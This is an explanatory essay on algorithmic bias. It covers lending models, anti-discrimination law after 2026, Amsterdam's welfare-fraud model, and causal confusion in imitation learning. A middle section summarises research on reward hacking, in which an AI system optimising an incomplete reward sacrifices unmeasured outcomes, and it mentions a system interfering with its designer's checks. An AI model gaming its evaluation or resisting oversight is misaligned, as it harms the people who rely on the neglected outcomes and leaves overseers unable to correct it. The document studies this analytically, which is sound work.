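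This is better evidence than a simulation because a company had removed the features from a real product. It also shows that proxy features alone don't fully explain the result. The tool's objective was to find people like those on the list, and changing the features doesn't change that objective. If the list is mostly male, an accurate result will be mostly male too.

In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled another case with the US Department of Justice. It agreed to retire Special Ad Audiences and to build a new system for delivering housing adverts. The system compares the people who see an advert with those who were eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to reduce differences by sex and estimated race. Meta therefore had to use the kind of information it had removed in order to correct the skew.

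### Training with the attribute, then averaging it out

Pope and Sydnor had proposed a way to use this information without treating anyone differently because of it. Their paper, *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011), concerns programs such as those that predict which unemployed workers will use up their benefits. Applied to the lender, the method has three steps:

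1. Train the model on all the features, including the borrower's group. It learns that renting adds $2 and that belonging to group B adds $6.
2. For each new applicant, ignore their actual group and calculate a forecast for each group they might belong to. An owner gets $4 as a member of A and $10 as a member of B.
3. Average these forecasts using each group's share of the whole population, which is one half. Every owner gets $7 and every renter gets $9.

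In symbols, the forecast is

Σ P(g) × E[Y|x, g]

This model's formula differs from the blind model's only in using P(g) instead of P(g|x), so it no longer infers a person's group from the other inputs. It applies the same mixture of groups to everyone, and renting no longer counts as a sign of belonging to B. Renters pay $2 more than owners instead of $5.60 more, and the difference between the groups' average forecasts drops from $3.36 to $1.20. The remaining difference exists because group B rents more.

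The lender needs to know people's groups to train the model but not to decide on an application, and two applicants with the same features always get the same forecast. Prince and Schwarcz list models of this general type, which isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables, among possible legal responses. They also suggest requiring firms to collect and disclose data on protected attributes, which the method needs for training.

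The method makes forecasts less accurate. In the example, the average squared difference between forecast and actual loss rises from 5.76 with the blind model to 9, because the method discards an informative guess at each person's group.

Averaging over the groups also cannot repair a biased label. Suppose the lender adds the cost of chasing late payments to renters' accounts but not to owners', which overstates every renter's loss by $3. A model trained on these records learns that renting adds $5 to the loss in both group A and group B. Averaging does not change the $5, and group B bears most of the error because it rents more.

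The method does better if all of the bias is tied to group membership. If the extra $6 for group B were purely a recording error, averaging would spread it evenly, and the forecasts would be $3 too high for everyone but would still rank owners and renters correctly. But the calculation is the same whether the $6 is an error or a real loss, so the lender has to find out which it is some other way.

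### Audits that explain discrimination away

The auditor of a finished model also has to decide which data to include. Suppose a lender charges $100 extra to anyone who applies by telephone, although these applicants repay as well as everyone else. If 10% of group A and 60% of group B apply by telephone, the average member of A pays an extra $10 and the average member of B pays an extra $60. An auditor who compares telephone applicants only with other telephone applicants finds that the groups pay the same.

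Auditors usually worry about leaving out a variable that would justify a difference between groups, such as a history of missed payments, because the omission can make a fair lender look guilty. But adding every available control can make a discriminatory lender look fair, because the discrimination may work through some of those controls. The law professor Ian Ayres called this problem included variable bias in 2005, and Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues proposed a way around it in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (2018).

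Their remedy is to control only for risk. An auditor first uses all the data to estimate how risky each person is, then compares the treatment of people with equal estimates. Applied to the telephone charge, this would reveal the $50. Using this method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, the researchers found that conventional tests could substantially understate racial disparities in who got frisked. The method needs a sound measure of risk, because if the auditor estimates risk from a biased label, the bias will seem to justify unequal treatment.

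*Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2021) proposes checking each feature with an input accountability test. In its example, a prison hires guards by height because the job takes strength. The test sets aside the variation in height that strength explains and checks whether the rest correlates with sex. Men tend to be taller than women of the same strength, so height fails the test and the prison should measure strength directly.

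This works well for a short list of features and a measurable quality. It is harder to apply to a lender with thousands of variables. Gillis notes that most of the features used to price credit correlate with some protected attribute, and that examining them separately misses what they reveal in combination. As the ten habits above show, the combination can reveal far more than any single feature.

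*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that ignores the inputs. It compares the profits that an American online lending platform made from different groups. The idea comes from the economist Gary Becker. A lender that prices risk correctly should earn about the same return from every group, because higher interest makes up for higher losses. If one group's loans are unusually profitable, the lender has probably been overcharging that group.

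The researchers had repayment records for 79,251 three-year personal loans that the platform made in 2019. The platform didn't know borrowers' race or sex, so it had estimated both from names and addresses. Loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, while loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. By this measure, the platform had undercharged Black borrowers and overcharged women.

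The gap did not seem to come from a cautious lender accepting lower returns from safer customers, since Black and male borrowers were among the riskiest and the platform had aimed for some of its highest returns from them. Nor did it seem to come from some groups being better at shopping around, since it persisted in a simulation, based on 125,345 later applications, in which everyone accepted the first offer.

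The most likely cause was the forecasts. The platform withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers trained a model on the same features, again without race or sex. This model underestimated how often Black borrowers defaulted and slightly overestimated how often women did. Adding race and sex corrected both errors but barely changed the model's overall ability to rank borrowers (from 0.665 to 0.667). With the corrected model, Black borrowers' approval rate would fall by 3 percentage points and their average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points. Women's approval rate would rise by 1.5 points.

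The invented lender shows how this can be consistent with the literature on proxy discrimination, which at first seems to predict the reverse. The lender's blind model puts too much weight on renting, which is proxy discrimination. Yet if the lender charged each borrower the forecast loss, it would collect an average of $9.68 from borrowers in group B and lose an average of $11.60 on them. The model has only partly rebuilt the attribute, so its forecasts reflect only part of the difference between the groups. Renters in group A would fare worst, paying $10.80 for loans that lose $6.

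Pope and Sydnor's averaging method would remove the proxy discrimination but worsen the lender's result on the profit test, since group B would pay $8.60. No technical improvement resolves this conflict, because it is about which risks people should pay for. The profit test is based on the view that people should pay for whatever risk they present, including risk that exists because of their group's history, while the averaging method is based on the view that they shouldn't pay for the part that only group membership predicts.

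The profit test is the easier of the two audits because it needs only cash flows and an estimate of each borrower's group. Repayments are also a fairly reliable label for what a lender stands to lose. However, the test can't identify which feature is at fault, and it doesn't cover people who never got a loan, so a lender could reject minority applicants at random and still pass by pricing the remaining loans perfectly. The results also come from one platform, although Coots and colleagues cite other work in which credit scores underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women.

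### American credit law after July 2026

Until this year, US regulators treated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 as forbidding both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is deliberately treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a lender's neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. A lender could defend such a rule by showing that it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means couldn't meet as well.

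The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulations under the Act, has dropped disparate impact. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and in effect since 21 July, states that the Act doesn't provide for an "effects test". Neutral criteria remain unlawful if they stand in for protected characteristics and somebody designed or applied them intending to favour or harm a group.

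The Bureau argues mainly from the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics and never mentions the effects of a lender's actions. When the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it relied heavily on a phrase about making housing "otherwise" unavailable, which does refer to effects. The Bureau adds that fear of liability pushes lenders to balance results by race, which may be unconstitutional, and that it could burden AI models that would expand credit. America's Credit Unions, in *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers*, agrees that the regulation's old wording discouraged innovative and inclusive lending.

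Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the proposal. Opponents answered that the Supreme Court had used the words "on the basis of" in 1971, when it first recognised disparate impact in employment, and that Congress borrowed them soon afterwards. A 1976 Senate report said courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The 2015 decision also allowed claims under a second section of the housing law with no wording about effects. The Bureau replies that this section is next to an exemption for property appraisers that would otherwise have been pointless, and that the credit law has no similar exemption.

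In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) finds it hard to believe that regulators and courts misread the Act for 50 years. The Bureau counts two federal appeals courts that accepted disparate impact under the Act and two that assumed it without deciding, and says none analysed the text closely. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), considers it unclear whether courts will accept the new reading. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to have the rule struck down, though NCLC notes that it hasn't asked the court to suspend it in the meantime.

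Whichever reading of the statute is correct, a test of intent is poorly suited to this kind of discrimination. The model overweights renting because doing so lowers its loss, and its developers may never find out. Several opponents told the Bureau that intent is especially hard to prove with automated models. The Bureau answered that deliberately using a stand-in for a forbidden input is still illegal, and that any remaining gap is Congress's choice.

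Under the rule, on the Bureau's reading, the Act no longer requires a lender like the one Coots and colleagues studied to fix a model that accidentally overcharges women. A lender that wants to fix the model anyway still can't use the most direct correction, because adding sex as an input would be disparate treatment. Disparate impact law was already an incomplete remedy. Barocas and Selbst warned in 2016 that employers could often defend a discriminatory model as a business necessity just by showing that it predicted well.

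### Where disparate impact still applies

Borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims over mortgages because the Fair Housing Act still covers them. The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation, but NCLC points out that the claims depend on the statute and the Supreme Court's decision. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, the main protection now comes from the states. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among those with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has written to remind lenders that a disparate impact may break state law.

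States have applied these laws to algorithms. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* mentions disparate impact rules that New Jersey adopted in 2025 and a settlement that Massachusetts reached the same year with a student lender over its AI models. Massachusetts objected to a feature that recorded the average default rate at each applicant's college. The rate carries information about both an applicant's prospects and their race, since Black and Hispanic students are more likely to attend colleges with high default rates. Under a test of intent, the state would have had to show why the lender chose the feature.

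Employment law also still recognises disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 tells federal agencies to avoid the doctrine wherever they can, but it doesn't stop private lawsuits. The best-known one about software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment system and got none of them. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied.

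The applicant's claim against Workday makes sense even if the software had no column for race or age. His applications named his college, Morehouse, which is historically Black, and a graduation date or a long career indicates a person's age. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally but let the disparate impact claims continue, on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. These rulings determined who could sue whom but did not decide whether the software discriminated.

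### Collecting sensitive data to look for bias

All the audits above require data on who belongs to which group. Lenders in the United States generally may not ask for this except on mortgage applications, so Coots and colleagues had to estimate race from names and addresses. They warn that such estimates can make racial disparities look smaller than they are.

European Union data protection law normally forbids companies to process information about ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds an exception for developers of high-risk systems, who may process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include most software for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness. Developers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough, and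 they must restrict access to the protected data and not share it with other parties. Sex and age aren't specially protected, so developers can more easily use them for testing.

The exception covers testing for bias and correcting it, and doesn't permit a lender to charge people more because of their ethnicity. The developer must also delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. If the mix of applicants changes a year later and a previously harmless feature begins to predict ethnicity well, the developer will have to collect the data again to detect this.

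## Can a correction move the harm to other people or other outcomes?

Amsterdam's welfare department checked a model for bias before relying on it. The department corrected the bias it found, but a different bias appeared when it used the model on real applicants.

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare benefits, a caseworker decides whether the application looks doubtful enough to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of their investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's decision, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The most detailed account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.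 The city gave the journalists its code and ran their tests on applicants' records, which privacy law prevented it from sharing.

Smart Check used 15 features, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, also lists income and housing situation. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity.

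The label marked applications that deserved investigation. It came from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that staff had applied it subjectively. The cases were also unusual because more than half carried the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

### Choosing a measure of bias

Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
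|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model looks biased against Dutch applicants in the last row and against everyone else in the other three. The city chose the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

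No correction could have equalised every row. Let p be the share of a group that needs investigation, d the share of its flags that are wrong, and r the share of needed investigations that the model finds. Then the chance of a wrong flag for someone who needs no investigation is

p/(1 − p) × d/(1 − d) × r

The table implies that p was 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others, which makes p/(1 − p) 0.89 and 1.48. Even if d and r were the same for both groups, the model would flag blameless non-Dutch applicants about 1.7 times as often as blameless Dutch ones. A more accurate model would lower both rates, but only a perfect one would remove the conflict. The values of p come from the staff's judgments, so label bias may explain part of the difference between the groups.

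### Reweighting the past

The model also wrongly flagged non-Western nationals at almost twice the rate of Western nationals. To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. Among the applications labelled as worth investigating, it gave less weight to those from non-Western nationals and more to those from Western nationals, and it did the opposite for the rest.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied a widely used formula for doing this:

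weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and 60% of A and 40% of B carry the label. Each labelled member of A gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 0.83, and each unlabelled member gets 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.25. In B, labelled members get 1.25 and unlabelled members get 0.83. In the weighted data, half of each group carries the label.

Reweighting changes no individual label, but it does change the averages that the model learns. The effect is like adding examples from a city where investigators had found errors equally often in both groups. Reweighting therefore partly changes the target. The new target is closer to the truth if staff had wrongly suspected members of A, but further from it if A's applications really contained more errors.

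In Amsterdam, reweighting nearly eliminated the gap in false flags between Western and non-Western nationals, but the difference between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. A model that flags fewer people from one group usually drops the doubtful cases first, so its remaining flags for that group become more reliable, while its flags for the other group become less reliable. The original model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting widened that gap. A city spokesperson later said that the city's bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

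Ionescu and colleagues isolated this kind of shift in harm in 3,000 rounds of simulation with correct labels. In one setting, a disease affected 13.5% of a minority group and 10% of the majority. With reweighting, the model missed 36.8% of the minority's cases instead of 30.7%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. This increase accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the harm.

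The smaller group moves further because reweighting pulls each group towards the overall average, which lies close to the larger group's. In a correctly specified logistic regression that includes group membership, the shift in a group's log-odds is

logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | group)

where logit p means the logarithm of p/(1 − p). This came to −0.26 for the higher-risk group when it was the minority and −0.07 when it was the majority.

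A missed case harms a patient but spares a welfare applicant an investigation, so in a welfare check the same shift would favour the group with more labelled errors and bring extra scrutiny to the other. The effect may differ in size for Smart Check, which didn't use nationality as an input, whereas the simulated models used each person's group.

### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the reweighted model in a 2023 pilot. The pilot ran from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. This table shows which group was more likely to be falsely flagged at each stage, and by how much where the sources give the difference.

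| Groups compared | Caseworkers | Original model | After reweighting | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch and non-Dutch | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Men and women | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

Non-Dutch applicants and men fared better under the corrected model than under the original, while Dutch applicants and women fared worse. The corrected model also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly better at picking applications that deserved flagging.

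Reweighting can't explain all of this. The model probably flagged too many people because the label was far more common in its training data than among ordinary applicants. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, and Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have solved that problem.

The model still put men at a disadvantage after reweighting, but it put women at a disadvantage in the pilot, even though the city had not tried to correct for sex. Since the model was the same, something other than the model must have changed, such as the mix of applicants or the way investigators judged them.

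For nationality, both causes may have contributed. The share of a group that gets a false flag equals the share flagged multiplied by the share of those flags that are wrong. In the original results, 39.60% of flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33.33% for the others. At those rates, the model would have to flag non-Dutch applicants 1.19 times as often as Dutch ones for the false-flag shares to be equal. A slight change in either quantity among new applicants can make the shares unequal. To find out how much reweighting contributed, the city would have had to run the original model on the same applications and investigate a sample of all applicants, including people neither version flagged.

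### Better measurement or a different aim

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot, saying he would have found it hard to justify a model with so much bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted to test it for about another year. The city shelved the project altogether in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

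Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that the city went back to caseworkers whose own decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals. He is right that cancelling the model didn't make the process fair. The city also had a reason to want better checks, because it had projected that Smart Check would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

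Some critics rejected the project's aim. The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables, but in March 2022 it called for the project to end. It argued that screening everybody was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, warned that a model balanced by nationality could still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in particular postcodes. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

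His proposal needs a different label, which no weighting of past fraud investigations would produce. Error rates can't settle this dispute either, because a city can spread needless investigations evenly and still carry out too many. Nearly thirty Dutch organisations have since written a non-binding guideline on profiling algorithms. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* reports that even with this guidance, technical methods won't be enough.

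### Rewarding some of what matters

Harm can also move from one outcome to another. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse an AI system whose reward covers only part of what its designer wants.

The state of the world, s, has L attributes that the designer cares about, and utility U(s) rises with each of them. Limited resources impose the constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. Both functions are continuous, and each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ. The reward rises with J of the attributes, where J < L, and does not depend on the rest. The AI system keeps changing the world until the reward is as high as possible.

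Theorem 2 concerns the states that are both feasible and worth at least u to the designer:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

The theorem requires this set to be compact for every u. Here, that means no attribute can go to infinity in either direction while the state stays feasible and good enough. If this condition holds, then for any u, any continuous reward that strictly increases in its J attributes, and any unrewarded attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or below whenever bₖ is less than B. Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some u, the system can maximise some incomplete reward without guaranteeing such a loss.

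The proof starts with the state that earns the highest reward among all those with utility of at least u, which exists by compactness. The system can then raise the reward by cutting attribute k a little and using the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute. The state with the maximum reward must therefore have utility below u.

The compactness condition usually holds when further increases in each attribute add less value or take more resources. The condition on the minimum also matters, because the damage is limited if the unrewarded attribute can't fall far.

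Suppose a welfare office has 48 staff hours and starts with 16 each on speed, accuracy and help with applications. The value of each is the square root of its hours. An AI system then reassigns staff. In the rows where it moves only 12 hours, it takes them equally from whatever the reward leaves out and divides them equally among whatever the reward includes.

| Reward | Speed | Accuracy | Help | Total value |
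|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 16 | 16 | 16 | 12.0 |
| Speed, after moving 12 hours | 28 | 10 | 10 | 11.6 |
| Speed and accuracy, after moving 12 hours | 22 | 22 | 4 | 11.4 |
| Speed, fully optimised | 48 | 0 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Speed and accuracy, fully optimised | 24 | 24 | 0 | 9.8 |

Adding accuracy to the reward protects accuracy, but the system then takes all 12 hours from help. At that stage, the total is worse than it would be if the reward left accuracy out. If the system continues to the end, help gets no hours under either reward, and including accuracy improves the total. Both rewards still leave the office worse off than it was at the start. The loss is limited because hours can't go below zero, whereas the theorem allows a loss of any size if the minimum is low enough.

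Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulated a system that recommends online content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. They tried every pair of attributes as the reward, and each time utility eventually fell below its starting level.

The theorem fits the Amsterdam case only loosely, because Smart Check had no fixed number of investigations to assign. It fits better where the total money or effort is fixed, as when a revised Medicare formula raises payments for some illnesses by cutting them for others.

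### Paying for measured tasks

Economists have studied this problem in employment. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression, which the tests don't measure.

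Holmstrom and Milgrom mainly study a case in which the burden of work depends only on the total attention a worker gives to all tasks, so higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others. They show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when one task is easy to measure and the worker responds strongly to pay. In general, the harder it is to measure a competing task, the weaker the incentive should be for the measured one.

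An employer can also split the work into separate jobs. One teacher could cover basic skills and earn a bonus for test results, while another taught higher-level thinking for a fixed wage. This protects the unmeasured work without measuring it. A designer who can only add terms to the reward doesn't have this option.

Unlike the system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a worker may care about unrewarded tasks. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for the same possibility in AI. They give each quality a true weight w and, if the evaluation covers it, a reward weight r. The system acts as if its weights were

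λr + (1 − λ)w for qualities that the evaluation covers

(1 − λ)w for the others

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives its behaviour. They prove that such a system puts no more effort into an uncovered quality than the designer would want, and in typical cases less.

If λ is one half and all the other weights are 1, the welfare office rewarded for speed would spend 32 hours on speed and 8 each on accuracy and help. Adding accuracy to the reward changes this to 21.3 hours each on speed and accuracy and 5.3 on help. The time spent on help falls by a third, yet the total value rises from 11.3 to 11.5. A correction can therefore raise the total value and still harm people who depend on an outcome it leaves out.

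Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designer wants, is a structural problem that developers can't fix like a bug. Their proof shows that some distortion remains, but it can be small if λ is small. They ran no experiments. They also predict that the problem grows as developers give systems more tools, because the number of pairs of tools that might interact rises from 45 with ten tools to 190 with twenty. But they treat a single overall score as covering only one quality, which seems too pessimistic. A score that rises with every quality covers them all, although user ratings of a chatbot's answers are unlikely to do so.

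### When a longer list helps

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition under which choosing the right attributes makes optimisation safe for a while. They define an attribute's sensitivity as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is the extra utility from spending a little more of the scarce resource on it. Theorem 3 assumes that U is concave, C is convex and the system wastes nothing, so that it cuts one attribute only to improve a rewarded one. If the reward covers the J most sensitive attributes and values them as the designer does, any small enough change that raises the reward also raises utility.

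Suppose the welfare office had started with 4 hours on speed, 4 on accuracy and 40 on help, giving sensitivities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.08. Rewarding speed and accuracy would then move hours away from help, where they do least good. Moving 12 hours would raise the total value from 10.3 to 11.6, and the total would keep rising until each task had 16 hours. Rewarding speed alone might not raise it, because the system might take the hours from accuracy. The longer list helps here because it includes every task that is short of hours. Once the three tasks have equal hours, though, continuing to reward speed and accuracy does harm.

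The designer therefore has to keep changing the reward or switch the system off in time. This works only if the system changes the world slowly compared with how often the designer checks, and doesn't interfere with the checks. If the designer can't assume that the system wastes nothing, switching it off immediately is the safest choice in the worst case.

Another remedy is to make the system hold every unrewarded attribute constant. Any gain in a correctly specified reward is then a real gain. But the designer left those attributes out because they were too hard to list or measure, and the system now has to recognise and protect them. If a designer can combine the two remedies, rewarding the most and least sensitive attributes at each step while holding the others fixed, the process converges on the best feasible state.

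Rewarding one task doesn't always draw effort away from others. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes how economists distinguish substitutes, where effort on one task makes another harder, from complements, where it makes the other easier. If checking facts also makes an answer easier to organise, rewarding accuracy improves clarity too. Wang and Huang likewise expect an unmeasured quality to be neglected less when work on a measured one also improves it. Before adding a measure, a designer should find out where the effort to improve on it will come from.

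### Records that earlier decisions changed

A correction can also harm later models, because decisions based on one model produce training data for the next. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past patrols have recorded 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second. A police force divides 100 hours of patrols a week in the same proportion, and every hour uncovers one crime. Each week it records another 60 crimes in the first district and 40 in the second. After a year the force has about fifty times as much data, but still wrongly estimates that the first district has 60% of the crime. If it had sent every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, that district's share of the records would have kept growing.

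Correcting the error requires data about how the records arose, rather than more records of the same kind. Dividing recorded crimes by patrol hours gives one crime an hour in both districts, as long as each gets some patrols. A welfare office that mostly investigates the people its model flags has the same problem, because it learns little about errors among everyone else. Investigating a random sample as well would supply the missing cases, but it would trouble some people whom nobody suspects.

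A figure from a 2023 study by Vaid and colleagues in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, reproduced by Newswise, explains how a hospital model's success can make later models perform worse. The model identifies patients at risk, staff prevent the bad outcome, and the medical records used to train later models then link the warning signs with survival.

Suppose 100 patients have a warning sign, and 30 of them will die without early treatment. Among 900 patients without the sign, 45 will die, or 5%. A model flags the first group, staff treat them early, and only 5 die. The new records show a death rate of 5% with or without the sign, so a successor trained on them gives the sign no weight. If the hospital switches to the successor, staff stop treating these patients early and deaths return to 30. Even before that, the original model will seem less accurate because early treatment prevents most of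 the deaths it predicts, and the hospital could retire it for that reason.

This resembles the case of the pneumonia patients whose asthma seemed to protect them, except that here the first model triggered the treatment. Adding a feature that records the treatment doesn't help if every patient with the sign received it, because the data contain no comparable patients who didn't receive it. Records from before the hospital introduced the model would still show the original risk, if patients and treatments haven't changed much since. Cases in which staff missed the alert would also show it, if they missed it by chance rather than because the patient looked well.

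## Why can an AI that sees more learn the wrong lesson from people?

A hospital model can spoil later records because staff act on its predictions. A robot or a self-driving car acts by itself, so its actions change what it sees a moment later. An extra feature can do harm in such a system even if every label is correct.

Imitation learning trains a model on recordings of an expert performing a task. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, every moment of a recording is a training example. The features are what the expert could see, such as the view through a windscreen, and the label is what the expert did, such as pressing the brake. If the expert drives well, the labels are sound, and by Proposition 1 more features can't hurt on average over cases like those in the training data. But once the model is driving, the cases it meets depend on its own actions.

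### The brake light

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine imagine two driving models with the same design. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. The first model learns to brake when the light is on and drives badly, while the second has to watch for pedestrians and drives well. The researchers call the first model's mistake causal misidentification, because the light accompanies braking but doesn't cause it.

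Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and 10 stops, and the driver brakes for 20 frames at each stop. The brake light comes on one frame after the driver presses the pedal and goes off one frame after the driver releases it. A model that brakes exactly when the light is on is wrong in two frames per stop, so it matches the driver in 98% of frames. A model that brakes for pedestrians but gets 50 frames wrong matches the driver in only 95%. But when the first model drives, the light starts off and only braking can turn it on, so the model never brakes, even for pedestrians.

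Testing the models on other recordings wouldn't expose this, because a human was working the pedal in those too. Switching the light on and off by hand would, because the driver would ignore it. De Haan and colleagues write the relevant probability as p(A | do(X)), where A is the expert's action and do(X) means somebody has set the observation X. Recordings supply only p(A | X), in which the light and the braking go together. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that gets all the do(X) probabilities right must have identified the true causes of the expert's actions.

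### With and without the extra input

The brake light is an illustration. In their experiments, de Haan and colleagues used the previous action, which works in much the same way. They compared models with and without it on five tasks: MountainCar (a weak car has to climb a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The experts were programs that had already learned the tasks by trial and error.

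All the models predicted the experts' actions on held-out recordings almost perfectly. The models without the extra feature approached the expert's score with more demonstrations, while those with it needed many more to do as well or failed completely. In Pong, the models with the feature predicted the expert's actions better than the others but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues also cite another team's driving experiments in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A model that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But when the two models drove, the one that saw past positions covered about half as much distance as the other and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38, although the collision figures varied a lot.

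### Finding out which inputs matter

To fix this, de Haan and colleagues propose working out which inputs the expert responds to. They train one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden. The Hopper task has 14 inputs and therefore 2¹⁴ = 16,384 subsets, too many to try one by one, so they try some of them and use linear regression to estimate how much each input helps.

To score a subset, the researchers either let the model act and added up its rewards, or asked the expert what to do in the situations where versions of the model disagreed most. Letting the model act worked better. In MountainCar and Hopper, it closed most of the gap within tens of attempts and picked out the right inputs. It also worked in the Atari games, once another network had compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Asking the expert closed part of the gap in the two simpler tasks but didn't help in the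 games.

Both versions of the remedy add a different kind of data rather than more recordings of the expert at work. One adds the results of the model's own actions, and the other adds the expert's advice about situations the expert would never have got into. Collecting this data requires letting a faulty model act, which does little harm in Pong but is dangerous on a road.

### Agents that copy the last action

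De Haan and colleagues added the misleading feature themselves. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue that the problem often arises even when no one adds such a feature, if a model can see its recent past. Developers have a good reason to supply that past, because a single camera frame doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving. But a model can work out from two consecutive frames what the expert just did, and experts mostly keep doing the same thing.

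A driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A model that always repeats the previous action would match this driver at every moment except when the driver sets off. If the model drove the car itself, it would wait at the light forever.

To look for such copycats, Wen and colleagues trained models to imitate an expert on six simulated robot tasks, giving them two consecutive observations at a time. They then used a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. In every task, the imitators' actions were easier to predict than the expert's. In Hopper, the squared error of the predictions was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the imitator. The imitators tended to perform worst on the tasks where their actions were most predictable. Some simulated cheetahs never started to run, and a walking robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same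 movement.

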